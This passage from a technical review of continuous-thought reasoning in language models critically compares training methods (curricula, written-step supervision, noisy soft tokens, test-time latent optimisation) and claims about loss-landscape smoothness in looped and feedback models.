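That conclusion is correct but unsurprising, since the training data contained no successful thoughts. It also doesn't describe Coconut, which, without a curriculum, trains on the correct answers and never imitates its own thoughts. A shortcut that always led to a wrong answer would have a high loss, and the gradient would push the model away from it. The difficulty must be that gradient descent gets stuck or converges to a mediocre solution, which the example leaves out.

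Their companion theorem, that training with a curriculum succeeds, relies on assumptions that instead favor success. It assumes that the curriculum in effect supplies samples of ideal thoughts, when it supplies only written steps. It also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, which isn't true of a transformer. The two theorems therefore differ mainly in the quality of the data they assume the model receives.

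A curriculum can't be strictly necessary, because CODI did better than Coconut on GSM8K without one. But CODI did train on written solutions, as Coconut does during its curriculum. Dropping Coconut's curriculum removes both the gradual schedule and the written solutions, so the table above doesn't show which omission hurt performance.

### Which supervision works

Chen and colleagues separated the two, again with GPT-2 and arithmetic word problems:

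| What the model trained on | Best accuracy on GSM8K, % |
|---|---|
| Answers only, no thoughts | 18.7 |
| Answers only, with thoughts (two versions) | 9.8 and 18.3 |
| Answers only, thoughts added in stages | 18.7 |
| Thoughts replacing written steps in stages | 31.2 |
| The same, without resetting the optimiser | 24.7 |
| The same, plus pulling thoughts towards the embeddings of their steps | 23.2 |
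| The same, plus decoding each step from its thought (one vector per step) | 34.9 |
| The same, with two vectors per step | 39.1 |
| Full written reasoning | 43.1 |

A gradual schedule without written steps gets the same score as using no thoughts. Written steps raise the score because each new thought then has to help predict the next step, which is much easier to learn from than a single answer at the end.

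Chen and colleagues also measured how much gradient reached each thought when the model trained on answers alone. Most of it reached the first thought, and little reached thoughts two to six. They call this attenuation, but vanishing gradients in a recurrent chain should produce the opposite pattern, with the weakest gradient at the first thought because it is furthest from the loss. A more likely explanation is that the first thought affects everything after it, through both the chain and the cache, so gradient reaches it by many routes. If that thought can then provide most of the available benefit, training would do little to develop the others.

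Optimisers commonly keep running averages of past gradients, and at the start of each new stage these averages still reflect the previous task. Clearing them between stages improved the score by 6.5 points. That is about two thirds of the gap that Hao and colleagues found between continuous thoughts and pause tokens, so details this easy to overlook can easily affect which method scores higher.

The choice of target also matters. Training a thought to be close to the average embedding of its written step lowered accuracy by 8 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the target, since averaging embeddings discards word order and much other information. Their own check suggests that this is a minor factor, because a model trained to answer from the true averages reached 41.2%, only about two points below written reasoning. Most of the loss must come from the model failing to produce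 those averages accurately, and they note that a small squared distance can hide errors in direction.

Training a decoder to recover the written step from the thought worked much better. The thought can then take any form, as long as the decoder can recover the step from it. Using two vectors per step added another 4 points, but it also gives the model more forward passes, so the gain may not come from the extra capacity of the second vector. With one vector for every written token, accuracy approached that of written reasoning but did not exceed it.

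This fits poorly with the flexibility conjecture, because the most successful supervision trains models to produce thoughts that can be translated into words. Chen and colleagues also trained a single probe to reconstruct written steps from the thoughts of all these models, and the models whose steps it reconstructed best were the most accurate. They conclude that the information preserved in the thoughts limits accuracy. But their probe can detect only information that was in the written steps, so it would miss useful thoughts that had no equivalent in words. The models in which it found the most information were also the ones trained to preserve the content of those steps.

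*INTACT* (2026) uses written steps but doesn't require latent steps to resemble them as closely. It freezes the language model and trains only a separate encoder that produces blocks of latent vectors. The frozen model reads the question with the first few steps written out, then again with latent blocks in their place, and the encoder learns to produce blocks that make the model's predictions for the rest of the solution match those from the first reading. A block only has to have the same effect as the step it replaces, so it doesn't have to correspond to words, but this stage doesn't reward it for being more useful than the written step. A second stage then trains the encoder on whether the answers are correct.

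### How training can produce superposition

Supervision from written steps can also produce continuous thoughts that hold several candidates. Zhu and colleagues had already shown that, on the graph-search task, a two-layer transformer with suitable weights can keep every reachable node in one vector. *Emergence of Superposition* studies whether gradient descent would find such weights when each training example shows only one path.

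The analysis concentrates on a single quantity, the index-matching logit $\mu$, which measures how strongly the model attends to edges that start at a node it has already reached. Suppose the current thought holds the set $R_c$ of nodes reachable within $c$ steps, in equal parts, and let $d_v$ be the number of edges that lead from this set to node $v$. If $\mu$ is the same for every node, the simplified model gives $v$ the score

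$$\xi_v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|R_c|}}\big(\mathbb 1[v \in R_c] + \mu\, d_v\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb 1[v \in R_c]$ is one if the model has already reached $v$ and zero otherwise. With $\mu = 0$, the model ignores the edges and can't search. A very large $\mu$ causes a different problem. Suppose that four nodes are already in the thought, and that two edges lead to one new node and a single edge to another. The scores of the new nodes differ by $\mu/2$. At $\mu = 2$, the softmax makes the first node 2.7 times as likely as the second. At $\mu = 20$, it makes it 22,000 times as likely, and the model has in effect committed itself to one branch because of a count that says nothing about where the destination is.

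The main result is that when training uses continuous thoughts, $\mu$ first grows and then stays bounded under mild conditions. Earlier analyses of transformers without continuous thoughts typically found that such quantities keep growing with the logarithm of training time. With a moderate $\mu$, the model gives comparable weights to several branches. This makes intuitive sense because a model with only one step of lookahead cannot determine which of the new nodes lies on the demonstrated path, so its best prediction is to spread weight across them. In the paper's experiments, the measured growth of the logits matched the theory.

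However, the proof starts with a model that is already close to the solution. It assumes that the first layer has learned to copy each edge's two ends to one position, that all embeddings are perpendicular to each other, and that attention is linear. It also assumes that earlier stages of the curriculum have produced a perfectly even superposition, and analyses the next stage. The proof is good evidence that superposition can arise from training on single paths. But those paths are written steps, so the result doesn't explain how a model could learn parallel search from answers alone.

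### Noise on soft tokens

Butt and colleagues wanted to train continuous reasoning without any written solutions and without backpropagating through the whole chain. Their solution was to put randomness back. They compute a soft token $u_{t+1}$ as usual and then add Gaussian noise to every coordinate:

$$\tilde u_{t+1} = u_{t+1} + \sigma\,\varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \varepsilon_{t+1} \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

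The noisy vector is what the model takes in at the next step. A chain of thoughts is now a series of random draws, like a sampled text, and each draw has a known probability density $\pi$:

$$\log \pi(\tilde u_{t+1} \mid \text{earlier steps}) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|\tilde u_{t+1} - u_{t+1}\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

That is all a policy-gradient method needs. If an attempt earned an advantage $A$, meaning its reward minus the average reward of other attempts at the same question, the contribution of this step to the update is

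$$\frac{A}{\sigma^2}\,(\tilde u_{t+1} - u_{t+1})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial u_{t+1}}{\partial \theta}$$

The update moves the model's mixture towards the noisy version if the attempt went better than average, and away from it if worse. For example, if the model put 55% on "north", the noise pushed the input towards "east", and the answer was right, the update shifts some weight to "east".

The noisy inputs of a finished attempt are stored numbers, so the model can process all its positions in parallel during the update, as it would with ordinary text. This made chains of up to 512 thoughts practical. However, the exact gradient is no longer available. Butt and colleagues estimate it from random attempts, as in the north-and-east example, and need 32 attempts per question.

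The experiments compared three kinds of token. Ordinary tokens were sampled at a temperature of 1. Soft tokens used a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities somewhat, plus noise about a third as large as a typical embedding. "Fuzzy" tokens used the same noise but a temperature of 0.0001, which makes the mixture practically the embedding of the most likely token. All three started from instruction-tuned models that could already reason in writing, so a soft token started out close to a word the model would have written anyway. This probably explains why supervising only the answers was enough here, although it had failed with GPT-2.

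The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent, averaged over three runs. Every model wrote ordinary tokens during the test, whatever it had trained with.

| Model and training problems | Attempts | Before training | Ordinary tokens | Fuzzy tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 1, greedy | 38.0 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 44.5 |
| | 32, sampled | 82.0 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 1, greedy | 38.0 | 34.6 | 42.6 | 43.5 |
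| | 32, sampled | 82.0 | 72.4 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 1, greedy | 44.4 | 20.2 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| | 32, sampled | 79.8 | 45.4 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 1, greedy | 29.0 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 54.7 |
| | 32, sampled | 81.0 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

Butt and colleagues summarise this by saying that continuous training matches discrete training on a single attempt and does better on 32. This slightly overstates the single-attempt performance of soft tokens, which scored more than four points below ordinary tokens for both models trained on MATH. Fuzzy tokens stayed within about a point of ordinary ones.

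On these problems, Llama 8B scored 44.4% before any training, 44.7% after soft training and 20.2% after ordinary training, so the gap between the two methods comes almost entirely from the harm done by ordinary training. Even on GSM8K, the model's greedy accuracy was 82.6% both before and after soft training. Much of the advantage on 32 attempts has the same cause. For Llama 3B trained on MATH, soft training left the score unchanged while ordinary training lowered it. Noisy training seems to be best at avoiding damage. On ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to the training, Llama 8B became less confident in the correct answers after ordinary training but not after soft or fuzzy training.

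There is little sign that the mixing is what prevents the damage. Fuzzy tokens, which contain almost no mixture, did about as well as soft tokens and sometimes better. Even models trained on soft tokens generally did best when tested with ordinary ones. After soft training on GSM8K, for example, Llama 3B scored 77.2% on that test with greedy ordinary tokens and 74.5% with noise-free soft tokens. If the model had learned to use information that only a mixture can carry, its score should have dropped when the mixture was removed.

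How the three versions explore may explain some of the difference. Before training, Llama 3B got 45% of GSM8K problems right when it sampled ordinary tokens at a temperature of 1, compared with 69% for fuzzy tokens and 65% for soft ones. Much of the training with ordinary tokens therefore had to go toward reducing errors caused by random sampling. The easiest way to do that is to make the model more certain of every word, which reduces variety. Consistent with this, Butt and colleagues found that training with ordinary tokens greatly lowered the entropy of sampled chains. Sampling ordinary tokens at a lower temperature would have been a fairer baseline. However, the gap in starting accuracy can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 8B started from similar levels in all three versions (65%, 69% and 64%) and still collapsed with ordinary tokens.

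The results also depended on where the noise was added. Llama 3B's accuracy on GSM8K ended below its starting level when noise was added to the last hidden state or to the scores of all the tokens, but improved when noise was added to the input embeddings. Input noise as large as a typical embedding did no harm, but training failed when the noise was three times that size.

### Thoughts that the model can do without

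If the benefit of continuous steps survives when the model goes back to ordinary tokens, researchers can plan from the start to discard those steps. Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* with LatentRec, a system that predicts which product a customer will choose next. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters reads the customer's history and writes the predicted product's four-symbol code.

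During training, LatentRec runs through two continuous thoughts before it writes the code that identifies a product. A small module converts each hidden state into a weighted average of 64 learned vectors, and an extra loss trains each thought to predict the first symbol of the correct code. After training, Su and colleagues remove the module, and the model writes the code immediately. The correct product was among its top ten suggestions for 6.56% of customers in the beauty category, compared with 6.25% for a model that wrote out its reasoning first. The relative gains in toys and sports were similar. LatentRec took 0.59 seconds per customer, while the model with written reasoning took 10.8 seconds.

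The gain in the beauty category is about 70 customers out of 22,400, and it comes mostly from the extra loss rather than the continuous steps themselves. Further training without thoughts raised the score from 6.25% to 6.29%, adding the thoughts raised it to 6.33%, and adding the extra loss raised it to 6.56%. Keeping one thought after training gave no consistent improvement. Nobody tried the same loss on pause tokens, a test that would show whether anything needed to be fed back. As with the chess model that Kshirsagar studied, the thoughts seem to have helped by changing the weights.

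LatentRec also shows that feeding hidden states back can destabilize training. The model's last hidden states have about 14 times the norm of its input embeddings, and when Su and colleagues fed them back directly while keeping the extra loss, training diverged in the first epoch. Training on written reasoning also helped stability. A version that had never trained on it did equally well with no thoughts, but after 16 thoughts its score fell to 5.83%, compared with 6.34% for the version that had.

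### Reinforcement learning after Butt

Later work has mostly kept the added randomness but changed its source. Zheng and Lee added Gaussian noise to the hidden states fed back into the model. With a suitable amount of noise, reinforcement learning clearly improved Coconut. It gave no stable improvement for SIM-CoT, a version of Coconut with a decoder that recovers the written steps, though SIM-CoT started from a much higher accuracy. They think the close supervision confines each thought to a narrow region, leaving little nearby to explore. If they are right, the supervision that worked best for Chen and colleagues hinders the training that could take a model beyond its written examples.

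One method has the model predict a mean and a spread for each thought, then samples the thought from that distribution. A decoder makes the thoughts readable. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and consistency between the decoded steps. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 4.1 points higher than earlier latent methods on four arithmetic tests.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LEPO*, replaced Gaussian noise with the Gumbel-Softmax method that Wu and colleagues had used on untrained models. If $z$ is the random mixture that the model drew at some step and $p$ its probabilities there, LEPO maximises

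$$A \sum_k z_k \log p_k$$

A successful attempt pulls the probabilities towards the mixture it used. When $z$ is a single token, this is the ordinary policy gradient. For a mixture of several tokens it is only an approximation, because the sum isn't the log-probability of drawing $z$.

They compared LEPO with GRPO, a widely used method for written reasoning that scores each attempt against others at the same question. On six mathematics tests, LEPO raised the average single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 43.5% to 45.3% and its pass@32 from 67.6% to 69.5%. About three quarters of the pass@32 gain comes from three problems, because LEPO solved one more than GRPO on each of two 30-problem tests and one 40-problem test. They also tuned LEPO's settings on MATH-500, one of the six tests.

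They tried between 32 and 2,048 soft tokens per problem before the model switched to ordinary text, and 32 or 64 worked best, so much of a long solution is still in words. Training with Gaussian noise gave worse results than GRPO, while training with Gumbel noise, which comes closest to sampling a token, gave better results. Without any noise, soft tokens were slightly worse than GRPO on one attempt (42.8%) and much worse on 32 attempts (62.1%).

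The LEPO paper and Butt and colleagues' paper report conflicting results on variety. When Zhou and colleagues reran Butt and colleagues' method on Qwen2.5-7B, its pass@32 was 62.3%, about five points below GRPO, whereas Butt and colleagues had found an advantage over ordinary training. Butt and colleagues got their best results by switching back to ordinary tokens for the test, and Zhou and colleagues don't report whether they did the same. Using soft tokens during the test would lower the score, but the two studies also used different training problems, which could contribute to the difference.

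TARPO, by Zhang and colleagues, adds no noise to the soft tokens and instead makes the choice between soft and ordinary tokens random. At each step, a small router uses the hidden state to assign a probability to each kind, and reinforcement learning trains the router together with the model. At the start of training, the router chooses an ordinary token 90% or 99% of the time, depending on the model. Averaged over three sizes of Qwen2.5, TARPO beat GRPO by half a point with one attempt and by 1.2 points with 32. For the largest model, nearly all of the 32-attempt gain came from three problems on a 40-problem test.

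On tests outside mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TARPO used 18% fewer steps than one trained with GRPO and scored 1.5 points higher on a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues also report a pass@32 of 84.8% on MATH-500, against 80.3% for Butt's method when tested with soft tokens. Butt and colleagues had reported 84.4% with ordinary tokens, which is only two problems out of 500 fewer than TARPO.

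## Whether the loss landscape is smoother

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mention smoother optimisation landscapes as a possible advantage of continuous thoughts, but they don't specify which landscape. The term usually means the training loss as a function of the model's parameters, and a smoother loss would make training easier. It could also mean a function of the thoughts themselves, with the parameters frozen, such as the probability of a good answer. Either function can be smooth while the other is rough, because a tiny change in a parameter can move a thought a long way. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) makes a related distinction between solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights and latent states that are stable under small disturbances.

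### Measuring curvature

Curvature over the parameters is the easier of the two to define. The Hessian, $H = \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal L$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss $\mathcal L$, with one entry for every pair of parameters. Each eigenvector is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Near a minimum, a gradient-descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum along each eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$.

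If the largest eigenvalue is 4, any learning rate above 0.5 makes training diverge in the corresponding direction. At a safe rate of 0.4, each step covers only 1.6% of the remaining distance to the minimum along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.04, so getting ten times closer takes about 143 steps. A landscape can therefore be hard to descend because it is sharp, meaning its largest eigenvalue is large, or because its eigenvalues are very uneven.

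The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to write out. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) instead multiplies the Hessian by a vector, which only requires differentiating twice. Repeating this multiplication turns a random vector towards the sharpest direction and gives the largest eigenvalue. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a measure that takes less compute, based on the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which the next training step increases the loss. It defines critical sharpness as $2/\eta_c$, so an $\eta_c$ of 0.001 gives a sharpness of 2,000. The measure reproduced known patterns in the Hessian, and the paper applied it to models with up to 7 billion parameters.

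Flatter minima are not always better, because they can have higher loss. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which noisier training tends to find wide basins and less noisy training finds deeper ones. The argument for flatness is an old hypothesis that flat minima generalise better because small shifts in the data raise the loss only slightly there.

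### Rivers and valleys

The most detailed landscape analysis of latent computation is about looped models. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (Gong, Liu and Teng, 2025) builds on Wen and colleagues' picture of the loss surface as a river valley, where the loss rises steeply up the sides and falls gently along the river. Training first descends to the valley floor and then has to keep moving downstream.

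Gong and colleagues define the river as all directions with eigenvalues at or below a small threshold, 0.02 in their experiment. The remaining $d$ directions form the valley, and two numbers describe its shape:

$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}, \qquad \mathcal E = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{1}{\lambda_i^2}$$

The condition number $\kappa$ measures how uneven the valley's curvature is, and the "average energy" $\mathcal E$ is large when some valley directions are barely steeper than the river. A U-shaped valley has low values of both, and a V-shaped valley has high values of both. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with four small examples, each with two valley directions:

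| Valley eigenvalues | $\kappa$ | $\mathcal E$ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.25 | U-shaped |
| 0.04 and 4 | 100 | 313 | V-shaped |
| 2 and 200 | 100 | 0.13 | Neither |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 1 | 625 | Neither |

They conjecture that a model without loops trains in a U-shaped valley, where it descends quickly and then gets stuck on a broad, flat floor. They suggest that a looped model trains in a V-shaped valley, where hopping between the uneven walls pushes it further along the river.

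Their theorems support part of this account. In a simplified loss where movement across the valley also produces a push along the river, the total push from one valley direction is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so a V-shaped valley can produce a larger push.

However, hopping doesn't increase the total push in this formula. A model hops when $\eta\lambda$ is greater than 1, because each step then overshoots the floor, so successive pushes have opposite signs and largely cancel out. With the same starting distance and coupling, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.04 produces 100 times the total push of one with an eigenvalue of 4, because the model approaches the floor slowly and is pushed the same way throughout. By this formula, the last valley in the table should have twice the expected squared push of the V-shaped one, yet Gong and colleagues say that a model gets stuck in the last valley.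 They also draw the model's starting point from a distribution centred on the valley floor, so the push is as likely to go upstream as downstream.

### One layer, and the same layer three times

The conjecture comes from an experiment with two tiny models, one that applies a single attention layer once and one that applies it three times. Each takes three letters, drawn from a, b and c, and predicts a fourth. Random tables set the probability of each letter following the one before. Gong and colleagues built a training set of 500 sequences in which likely sequences appear often and unlikely ones rarely. They called the most probable 40% simple and the least probable 40% hard.

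Both models learned the simple sequences within about 150 of the 600 passes through the data. The single layer then stopped improving on the hard ones, while the looped model's accuracy on them rose from 44.65% to 54.72%. Over the whole training set, the final difference was smaller, with the looped model at 72.3% and the single layer at 69.3%.

The curvature of the two models also differed. For the single layer's value matrix, the part of attention that determines what information moves between positions, the eigenvalues hardly changed after the start of training, and the largest was about 0.83. In the looped model, most eigenvalues first shrank towards zero, then new large ones appeared, and then the pattern settled, with the largest at about 2.84.

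By the usual measures, looping made the landscape less smooth, because the valley was sharper and more uneven. If Gong and colleagues are right that this helps, smoothness can't be what makes looping useful.

It is less clear that the landscape caused the better accuracy. In this task, the fourth letter depends only on the third, so the best rule has one guess for each of the three possible third letters. A model can beat that rule on the training set only by memorising chance patterns in the 500 sampled sequences. The looped model's higher accuracy therefore means that either the single layer never fully learned the rule or the looped model did some memorising. The looped model was also more accurate on longer, unseen sequences, which is some evidence that it learned more than chance patterns.

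We should also expect higher curvature when a model uses the same weights several times. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and has to output 1. If it applies the weight once, the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ has a curvature of 1. If it applies the weight three times, the loss is $\tfrac12(w^3-1)^2$, and the curvature at $w=1$ is 9, because changing the weight alters all three applications.

Gong and colleagues tried to rule out depth as the explanation by testing three layers with separate weights. The largest Hessian eigenvalue for the first layer was only about 0.28, so they concluded that the V-shaped valley comes from recursion itself. But they measured each layer separately, which leaves out the interactions between layers. In the small example above, with three separate weights, each weight has a curvature of 1 on its own, but the largest eigenvalue for all three together is 3. A fair comparison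 would use the Hessian of all three layers together.

The experiment provides even less evidence about continuous thoughts, because neither model produces intermediate tokens. It compares a looped model with one that doesn't loop, so the looped model also gets three times the computation. Gong and colleagues present the two valley shapes as conjectures and leave proving them to future work.

### Larger tests and SHIFT

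Gong and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models on five tasks: parity, addition, copying, binary sums and finding the unique items in a list. The looped and unlooped models had the same number of parameters. All of them reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training data early on, but only the looped models stayed accurate on longer sequences. Gong and colleagues did not measure the Hessian here because it was too hard to analyse directly.

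The result fits their conjecture, but it also has a simpler explanation. The looped models ran one loop per item in the training sequences and could set the number of loops for longer ones, whereas the unlooped models had a fixed depth. Computing the parity of a longer list takes more steps if a model works through it item by item, so being able to run more steps is an advantage whether or not the landscape is smoother.

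The paper proposes SHIFT, which first trains the model without loops, then adds them after the validation loss stops falling and the size of the gradient subsequently settles. On the letter task, SHIFT switched after about 120 passes through the data, and training was about 1.26 times as fast with no loss of final accuracy. On the five larger tasks, it switched between steps 16,000 and 38,000 out of about 50,000. Accuracy collapsed at the switch but recovered quickly, and the final results were comparable to looping from the start.

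To justify the switch, Gong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gradients of the two models never point in opposing directions. The proof covers only a single layer of simplified attention. SHIFT is useful for saving computation, but it is weak evidence for the valley shapes, because unlooped steps require less computation, so any schedule that starts with them could save time.

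### Adjusting the thoughts with the weights frozen

The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes methods that freeze the model's weights and optimise its latent states while it works on a question, so they search the loss landscape over those states directly. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (Kumar, Kaloga et al., 2026) gives the basic reason to think this can work. A transformer is a continuous function of its input vectors, so a small change to an input should produce a nearby hidden state. The paper adds that continuity doesn't make every point in the space useful.

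The probability of any particular text changes smoothly as a continuous thought changes, but with greedy decoding the final answer can still jump from wrong to right.

LatentSeek, introduced in *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), has this problem even during the reasoning. It takes the last hidden states from the first part of a written solution, typically the first fifth, adjusts them, and converts them back into tokens. The model then finishes the solution and scores its own work between −1 and 0. Because the score is never positive, an update can only push the hidden states away from the current tokens, and it pushes harder when the score is worse.

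Even so, average accuracy across five models rose from 73.4% to 83.3% on GSM8K with one of the two prompts, and from 4% to 10% on the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Correct answers sometimes followed unintelligible text. Li and colleagues warn that changing too many hidden states can make the text so incoherent that the model's scores become unreliable.

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, avoid converting the adjusted vectors into tokens. They place the sentence "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step" after the question and adjust its hidden states halfway up the network. Every later token can attend to these states, so gradients from the whole solution can reach them. Yu and colleagues also tested simpler versions on five models and three benchmarks:

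| Version | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 60.5 |
| Added sentence, no adjustment | 62.0 |
| Hidden states adjusted in random directions | 64.2 |
| Hidden states adjusted with gradients | 66.6 |

About 60% of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on gradients. Gradients help, but a random walk should not do this well if the benefit came mainly from following a smooth slope. In the full set of tests, which also used a second answer format, GradCuit averaged 64.5%, compared with 62.1% for a majority vote over several written solutions.

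GradCuit was also fairly insensitive to step size. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, its accuracy stayed between 51.4% and 53.8% across a fourfold range of step sizes, while LatentSeek's ranged from 47.6% to 51.8%. We would expect this on a smooth surface, but also from a method that still works with random directions. The best layers to adjust were between a quarter and halfway up the network.

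Ye, Liang and Shan (2025), in *Thinking on the Fly*, don't use backpropagation at all. Their method, LTPO, appends placeholder tokens to the question, adds random noise $\varepsilon$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ to their input vectors $h$, and updates them according to the model's confidence $R$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\, R(h + \varepsilon)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}$$

Since $R$ is always positive, every update moves in the direction of the noise, and higher confidence only makes the step longer. A single update is therefore mostly random, and updates favor good directions only on average.

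With Llama-3.1-8B, LTPO raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 42.4% to 48.7%, but unoptimised placeholders already reached 45.9%. With Qwen3-14B, LTPO scored 10% on each of two AIME tests, no better than written reasoning. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that confidence is an imperfect guide to correctness, so a method can raise confidence and still reach a wrong answer.

*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (Yuan, Jin et al., 2026) introduces ReLAT, which also uses gradients while answering a question but applies them to a small set of temporary weights rather than directly to the thoughts. The model produces 16 soft tokens from the question and then tries to reconstruct the question from them. The reconstruction error passes back through the soft tokens to the temporary weights. After 16 updates, the model answers from the question without the soft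 tokens and then discards the temporary weights. The results therefore concern the loss landscape over weights rather than over continuous thoughts.

On AIME 2024, ReLAT raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% (from 15 to 22 of 30 problems). On AIME 2025, ReLAT scored 63.3%, a version that reconstructed the question without soft tokens scored 50.0%, and the original model scored 46.7%. Passing the gradient through the thoughts may therefore be useful, although ReLAT solved only four more problems than the version without soft tokens.

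ReLAT was much more sensitive to the learning rate than GradCuit. On AIME 2024, its accuracy was 63.3% at a learning rate of 0.00001, 73.3% at 0.00002, 60.0% at 0.00005 and 53.3% at 0.0001. With so few problems, some of this variation is chance, but the highest rate lost most of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues suggest that large updates distort the model's internal representations. ReLAT is also slow, taking 1,168 seconds per problem compared with 434 for the original model. To save time, *Amortized Latent Steering* (2025) computes one correction vector in advance, from the difference between successful and failed solutions, instead of optimising separately for each question.

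Optimisation can also move thoughts away from inputs that the model can use. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports that exploring with soft tokens during reinforcement learning can do this, after which the model may never stop generating. The paper points out that an average of several good thoughts need not be a good thought. For example, blended vectors introduced errors in the text-cramming experiments of Kuratov and colleagues. Higher-loss regions can therefore lie between low-loss ones, even though the loss changes smoothly from point to point.

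### The missing comparison

No published work appears to compare curvature, sharpness or gradient size between training with continuous thoughts and training with written tokens. The claim that continuous thoughts have a smoother loss landscape is therefore untested.

Continuous thoughts might even make the loss landscape less smooth. With six continuous thoughts, a change to one weight affects all seven passes, as it does in a looped model. In the one-weight example, seven applications would raise the curvature from 1 to 49. By contrast, when a model trains on a written solution, the tokens are fixed, so a change at one step does not alter the next token. Real networks have normalisation and shortcuts between layers that could greatly reduce this effect, so only measurement can show whether it matters.

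Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, already have most of what is needed to compare loss landscapes. They start several continuous methods from a model trained on written reasoning and train a small set of added weights, but they report accuracy, not curvature. On solutions averaging about 350 tokens, the best continuous method reached about 40% of the accuracy of written reasoning. A rough landscape is one of many possible reasons for this gap.

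Researchers could measure the landscape by training versions of a model that use written tokens, continuous thoughts or pause tokens, all from the same starting point and with the same trainable weights. They would have to calculate curvature from the loss on the answer alone, because training on written reasoning normally also includes a loss on every reasoning token. They should compare the versions at equal loss and at several points in training, since curvature changes as a model learns. Varying the number of thoughts would show whether curvature grows with the length of the chain.

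For the written version, researchers would need to measure the loss both on fixed solutions from the training data and on reasoning the model samples itself, averaged over many samples. The second measurement is needed because continuous thoughts are supposed to help most when a model learns from its own steps. Researchers would also need to record gradient noise separately.

Doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next can leave a model's output unchanged while changing the curvature of the loss, so raw eigenvalues would not be enough to compare smoothness. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* therefore also measures how the loss changes along directions scaled to the size of the weights. The most practical check would be to find the best learning rate for each version, continuous and discrete, and count the steps each takes to reach the same loss. If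 continuous thoughts make the landscape smoother in a way that matters for training, the continuous version should tolerate a higher learning rate and reach that loss in fewer steps.

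## Evidence from larger models and deployed systems

Many of the training experiments so far used small models and added continuous steps to a model that had already learned to predict text. Both choices can distort the results. Raschka describes a study of looped models in which the ordinary transformer did best at 135 million parameters, but the looped version caught up at larger sizes and often did better.

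The researchers who built Nanbeige4.2-3B found that training with the loop from scratch worked better than adding it to a finished model. The same could be true of feedback between tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that pretraining on single tokens causes the last layers to narrow their output to one word. A model trained with feedback from the start might not develop this tendency.

### Recycler

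*Recycler* (2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, introduces feedback as early as pretraining. The model still chooses a token at every step, and a small adapter $A$ combines that token's embedding with the previous hidden state to form the next input:

$$u_{t+1} = A\big(e(x_{t+1}),\, h_t\big)$$

The model has already computed $h_t$ to choose the token, so reusing it adds almost no computation during generation. The Latent Recurrent Transformer of Huang and colleagues reuses a state in much the same way and also needs only one pass per token.

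The idea came from an observation about multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead. In the setup described in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), each extra head on top of the main model produces its own hidden state and scores it with the model's usual table $W$ to predict a token further ahead. Training adds the heads' losses, scaled by a constant, to the ordinary loss. In the recurrent version, each head takes in the hidden state from the step before as well as a token embedding. *Recycler* reports that such a head, with about 2% of the main model's parameters, had a loss comparable to that of a standalone model about 25% of the main model's size.

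This is striking, but the head starts from a hidden state that the main model has computed from the whole text, whereas the standalone model starts from the raw tokens. The observation shows that a hidden state contains a lot of useful information about what comes next. It doesn't show that the main model is short of this information, because the main model can also read its own cache at every layer. A better control would be a head that gets the token and the main model's cache but not the last hidden state.

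ByteDance's researchers therefore tested the feedback on the main model itself, using a training pipeline with the usual stages of pretraining, fine-tuning on example responses, continued pretraining, and reinforcement learning. The gains were largest in reasoning and mathematics. Adding the feedback earlier in training helped more, but adding it later still worked. The resulting models outperformed models with two to three times as many parameters.

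The advantage of starting early makes sense if the model has to learn both what to put in its last hidden state and how to use that state as input to its first layer. But a model that gets the feedback earlier usually also trains with it for longer, so a fair test of timing would have to give each model the same amount of training with feedback.

Parameter counts can also understate how much computation feedback requires. Training with exact feedback can't process a text in parallel, and Wang and colleagues needed extra passes over some batches to get around this. A model trained with two passes per batch uses about as much training computation as an ordinary model twice its size, so it should outperform ordinary models of its own size even if the feedback adds no new information.

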